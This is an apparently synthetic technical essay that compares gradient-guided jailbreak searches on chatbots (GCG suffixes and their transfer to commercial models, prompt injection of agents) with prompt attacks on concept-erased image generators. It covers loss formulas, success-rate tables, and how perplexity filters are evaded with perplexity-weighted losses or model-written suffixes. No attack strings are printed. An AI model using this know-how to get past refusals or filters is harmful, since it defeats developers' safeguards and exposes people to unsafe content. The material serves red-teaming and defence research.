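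### Skipping the generation

Chatbots and diffusion models both work in steps, one writing token after token and the other removing noise round after round. Searches on both avoid running those steps, and they can do so for the same reason: the program knows the target in advance. GCG's loss is a sum over the $H$ tokens of the agreeable opening:

$$-\log p(x^\star_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = -\sum_{i=1}^{H} \log p(x^\star_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n},\, x^\star_{n+1:n+i-1})$$

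Each term depends only on the prompt and on earlier tokens of the opening, which are already known, so the model computes every term in one forward pass. If an opening has three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, its probability is 0.36 and the loss is 1.02. A diffusion model allows a similar shortcut, because the program can create the noisy picture for any denoising step directly by adding noise to a known picture.

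GCG's loss is exact, so the same suffix always gets the same score and the program can reliably rank 512 candidates. The error of an image generator's noise predictor depends on the time step and on the noise that the program drew, so the best of 512 candidates under one draw may not be the best under another. This may be one reason why P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk follow the gradient directly instead of testing a shortlist.

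Newer generators make the gradient more expensive. Jiang and colleagues calculate that the T5 embeddings in FLUX.1 contain nearly 18 times as many numbers as CLIP's, and they conclude that prompt attacks designed for Stable Diffusion often fail on FLUX. The results of Tae and colleagues don't fit that conclusion well. These are the shares of prompts that produced nudity under their strict judge, averaged here over six erasure methods:

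| Generator | No attack | UnlearnDiffAtk | P4D | Ring-A-Bell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | 7.60% | 15.91% | 12.87% | 20.41% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 8.60% | 6.14% | 5.85% | 13.04% |

All three attacks did better on FLUX.1 than on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The two gradient methods, which were built for Stable Diffusion 1.4, did worse on it than no attack. The judge and the adapted code probably explain more of this than the architecture does. Still, nothing in the table suggests that a newer architecture alone defeats prompt search. Ring-A-Bell, which used no gradients, did best on both generators.

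### What a safeguard does to the gradient

A chatbot's refusal comes from the same network that the tester differentiates. Even when the model firmly refuses, a compliant opening to its reply keeps some small probability, so there is always a gradient to follow. A filter outside an image generator removes that gradient, so Lyu and colleagues needed a random restart for searches that began with refusals.

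An erased model draws something else instead of refusing, and the search can still measure how far its noise estimate is from the target. FLUX.1 processes text and picture together, without separate cross-attention layers, but Jiang and colleagues found that erasure methods still reduce the attention between the picture and the tokens that name the concept. This helps explain why a different wording can bring the concept back. They couldn't reverse the suppression just by training the model to raise that attention again, because the attention values grew out of control and the pictures came out badly distorted.

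### Counting and judging successes

Testers can often turn off a chatbot's randomness. Zou and colleagues did this for the ChatGPT and Claude models by setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose its most likely next token each time. An image generator starts each picture from new random noise, which testers of a hosted service often can't control, so image studies commonly make three or four pictures per prompt and count the prompt as a success if any of them is unsafe.

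Language-model tests that leave the randomness on use the same generous counting. For Google's PaLM-2, Zou and colleagues sampled eight answers to each request and counted the request if any answer complied. One of their suffixes scored 36.1% this way, though as few as 4.5% of the individual answers could have complied.

Success is sometimes easier to check in text than in pictures. If the task is to make a chatbot output an exact string, a program can check for a match. Searching for refusal phrases also takes little compute, though it often misclassifies replies with a polite opening as compliance. Neither check works on a picture from a model that has had a concept such as "church" erased, because the picture contains no words of refusal and many different pictures can show a church.

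Text answers and pictures are hard to judge for different reasons. A chatbot can agree to a request and then give vague or wrong instructions, so a judge needs some knowledge of the subject to tell whether the answer is harmful. The subject of a picture is usually obvious, but people disagree about how explicit it is. Kharlapenko and colleagues wrote criteria for Gemini to judge DALL·E 3's pictures of violence, hate, self-injury and suicide, but people considered only about half of the pictures it flagged to be explicit. Gemini also missed nearly two thirds of the explicit pictures of suicide.

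### How far GCG's suffixes carry over

The claim that made GCG famous was that suffixes found on small open chatbots also worked on commercial ones. Zou and colleagues searched on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open chatbots, and tried the suffixes on 388 new requests:

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
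| With an instruction to begin agreeably | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Suffix found on Vicuna | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix found on Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| Any of several suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The rates people usually quote come from the last row, which counts a request if any suffix in the collection worked on it. The paper reports these rates inconsistently, giving 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4 in its text but "up to 84%" for both in its introduction. The Vicuna row also makes the attack look stronger, since it shows the better of two suffixes. For Claude 2, the full collection worked on about eight of the 388 requests.

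Transfer improved during the first half of a 500-step search and then declined, although the loss on the open models didn't go back up. The later steps probably overfitted the suffix to those models, much as long PEZ prompts overfitted to CLIP.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, repeated the search and tried the suffixes on 13 open chatbots. They subtracted the success rate without a suffix from the rate with one, a correction that UnlearnDiffAtk's published rates also need. Instead of checking answers for refusal phrases, they used Llama Guard, a model that classifies answers as harmful or harmless. They tested on the same 25 requests they had used for the search, which should have made success easier.

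The suffixes worked on some chatbots but on average did not raise the success rate on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat or one version of Starling-7B. Developers had trained all three on comparisons between better and worse answers, a process called preference optimisation. Chatbots that had only learned to imitate examples of good answers were much easier to attack. The suffixes did not transfer even between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2-Chat.

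Meade and colleagues object that GCG doesn't reliably find transferable suffixes. They did reproduce the transfer to GPT-3.5, though they saw little on GPT-4. But when they searched on both sizes of Llama-2-Chat at once, two of the three resulting suffixes produced no harmful answers from either. This much variation between runs could help explain why published success rates for shared suffixes on Llama-2-7B-Chat differ so widely.

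The gap between model families was still wide in 2026. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) optimised GCG suffixes on the open model Qwen3-4B for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent reads. The suffixes succeeded in very roughly a quarter to a third of cases on larger Qwen3 models, but in less than 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a partial exception, at 7.7% for suffixes optimised on several tasks at once. The test used only 20 pairs of tasks, and hijacking an agent isn't the same as getting a harmful answer, so these rates can't replace the ones from 2023.

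Suffixes transferred within the Qwen family but not within the Llama-2 family. These results don't necessarily conflict, because suffixes optimised directly on Llama-2-13B-Chat raised that model's rate of harmful answers by only four percentage points on average, which left little effect to transfer. A fair test of transfer needs suffixes that work well on the model they were optimised on.

A shared text encoder probably explains part of the pattern of transfer between image generators. Chatbots from different companies don't share a component like that. Zou and colleagues suggest that they may share training data instead, because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. This would explain why suffixes developed on Vicuna worked better on OpenAI's models than on Claude 2. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that suffixes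 transfer more often when they push a model's internal state further away from the direction associated with refusing.

Image prompts can also transfer between models through the ordinary words they contain. A gibberish suffix used on a language model contains few ordinary words, so it has to work by preventing the model from refusing, and each company trains refusal differently.

### Perplexity filters

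Gibberish is also easy to detect. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a filter that admits a prompt $X$ only if its average surprise per token stays below a threshold $T$:

$$-\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{i} \log p(x_i \mid x_{0:i-1}) < T$$

A filter that checks a prompt's average surprise per token can miss a short burst of gibberish in a long, ordinary request. Suppose a request has 60 tokens with an average surprise of 3, and a suffix adds 20 tokens with an average of 11. The whole prompt averages 5, so it passes a filter with a threshold of 6. Jain and colleagues therefore also tried a windowed filter, which checks each stretch of ten tokens separately. In this example, it would find a stretch averaging 11 and block the prompt.

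Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest perplexity among the plain harmful requests, so that the filter would flag none of them. The basic filter let through at most 1% of GCG's prompts on five chatbots, and the windowed filter let through none. They say that the filter also flagged about one in ten normal instructions. The averages were 6% for the basic filter and 9% for the windowed one, rising to 11% and 15% with Vicuna as the language model.

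An attacker who knows about the filter can add perplexity to the loss, but this worked poorly with GCG. With a small weight on perplexity, nearly all the prompts passed the basic filter, but only about 20% passed the windowed one. Larger weights made the attack no more successful than the plain request. Shorter suffixes did somewhat better at the same small weight. Ten-token suffixes succeeded 52% of the time and passed the windowed filter 32% of the time, compared with 32% and 17% for 20-token suffixes.

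Jain and colleagues claimed only that the filter held up against the optimisers available in 2023. AdvPrompter got around the filter the next year by having a language model write the suffix, and Liu and colleagues later did the same for image generators with APT.

A perplexity filter may be harder to use on image prompts than on chatbot prompts. People often write image prompts as strings of subjects, styles and artists' names, and a language model assigns these strings a lower probability than normal sentences. A threshold based on chatbot instructions would probably block many ordinary image prompts.

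### Language models inside image generators

Developers now build image services around language models, which makes the two settings more alike. In March 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* described an image generator "embedded natively, deep in the architecture" of GPT-4o. The model is autoregressive, which means it produces a picture piece by piece, each depending on those before it, as a chatbot writes text. Google's Nano Banana models similarly belong to its Gemini family.

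An image generator inside a chatbot can refuse requests the way a chatbot does. OpenAI measured the effect of these refusals with an automatic test built from thousands of human red teamers' conversations. With only its prompt and output filters on, the system avoided forbidden output in 95.5% of cases and refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. Adding the chat model's own refusals raised these rates to 97.1% and 14.4%. This removed about a third of the remaining failures but more than doubled wrongful refusals.

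Language models have also moved into the filters. OpenAI screened requests to ChatGPT Images 2.0 with classifiers, but for Images 2.5 OpenAI describes checks by a language model at that stage. (OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page already lists a card for a newer version, Images 2.6.)

On prompts written to cause violations, the larger Images 2.5 model showed an unsafe picture 1.09% of the time, compared with 1.64% for Images 2.0, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Only 10.4% of the prompts for sexual content led to a safe picture. The service blocked 89.1%, and 0.52% got through, which fits one picture out of 193 prompts. For hate, 87.7% led to a safe picture and the service blocked only 11.9%. So a prompt that makes the generator produce sexual content achieves very little on this service, because the service blocks nearly every sexual-content prompt that doesn't lead to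 a safe picture.

Prompt rewriting creates a further problem for a gradient search, because a plain description would survive rewording much better than a gibberish suffix.

Open combined models may lack these protections. *UniSAFE* (2026) found that none of the open models it tested refused unsafe requests, while the commercial ones refused through both outer filters and the model's own replies. But *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) found that the open model Bagel was safe on 63.59% of unsafe requests for pictures. It also reports refusal rates of 20% for self-harm and 40% for dangerous behaviour. The two studies may disagree because they used different prompts or counted refusals differently.

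Refusals, like concept erasure, can also depend on a prompt's wording. *Modal Aphasia* (2025) tested this on Janus-Pro, an open model that treats text and pictures as one sequence of tokens. The researchers trained several copies of the model to decline requests for pictures of feet, a harmless stand-in for unsafe content. When a prompt used a rare expression for feet, only one copy ever refused. The others, like the first erased diffusion models, had learned to react to the usual name.

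GCG's original loss would suit a model like Janus-Pro, which can start either a refusal or a picture and assigns a probability to each. A search could raise the probability of starting a picture, just as GCG raises the probability of an agreeable opening, without needing a noise estimate or a reference picture. But anyone with the weights can force the model to start a picture, as *Modal Aphasia* did in another of its tests, so the search would matter mainly if its prompts also worked on closed services.

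Published gradient-guided prompt searches on such combined models are hard to find. *Unsafe by Reciprocity* (2026) notes that earlier attacks on them mostly tried to get harmful text, and that one used GPT-4o to write its intermediate prompts. *Obliviate* (2026) adapts ESD's method of steering away from a concept to autoregressive image generators. It tests the result on standard red-teaming prompts and leaves adversarial prompt optimisation to future work, so its low failure rates are open to the same doubt as those of other defences tested only on fixed prompts.

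Safety training on the language side seems to carry over partly to pictures. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026) took directions associated with safety from the language models Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, mapped them into several image generators and reduced the share of unsafe pictures on I2P. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) removed every picture that any of four classifiers flagged, then trained image generators from scratch on the remaining data. The models still produced unsafe pictures 13.6% of the time. A text encoder with safety training lowered this only to 9.6%, and Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the rest of the generator also contributes to the problem.
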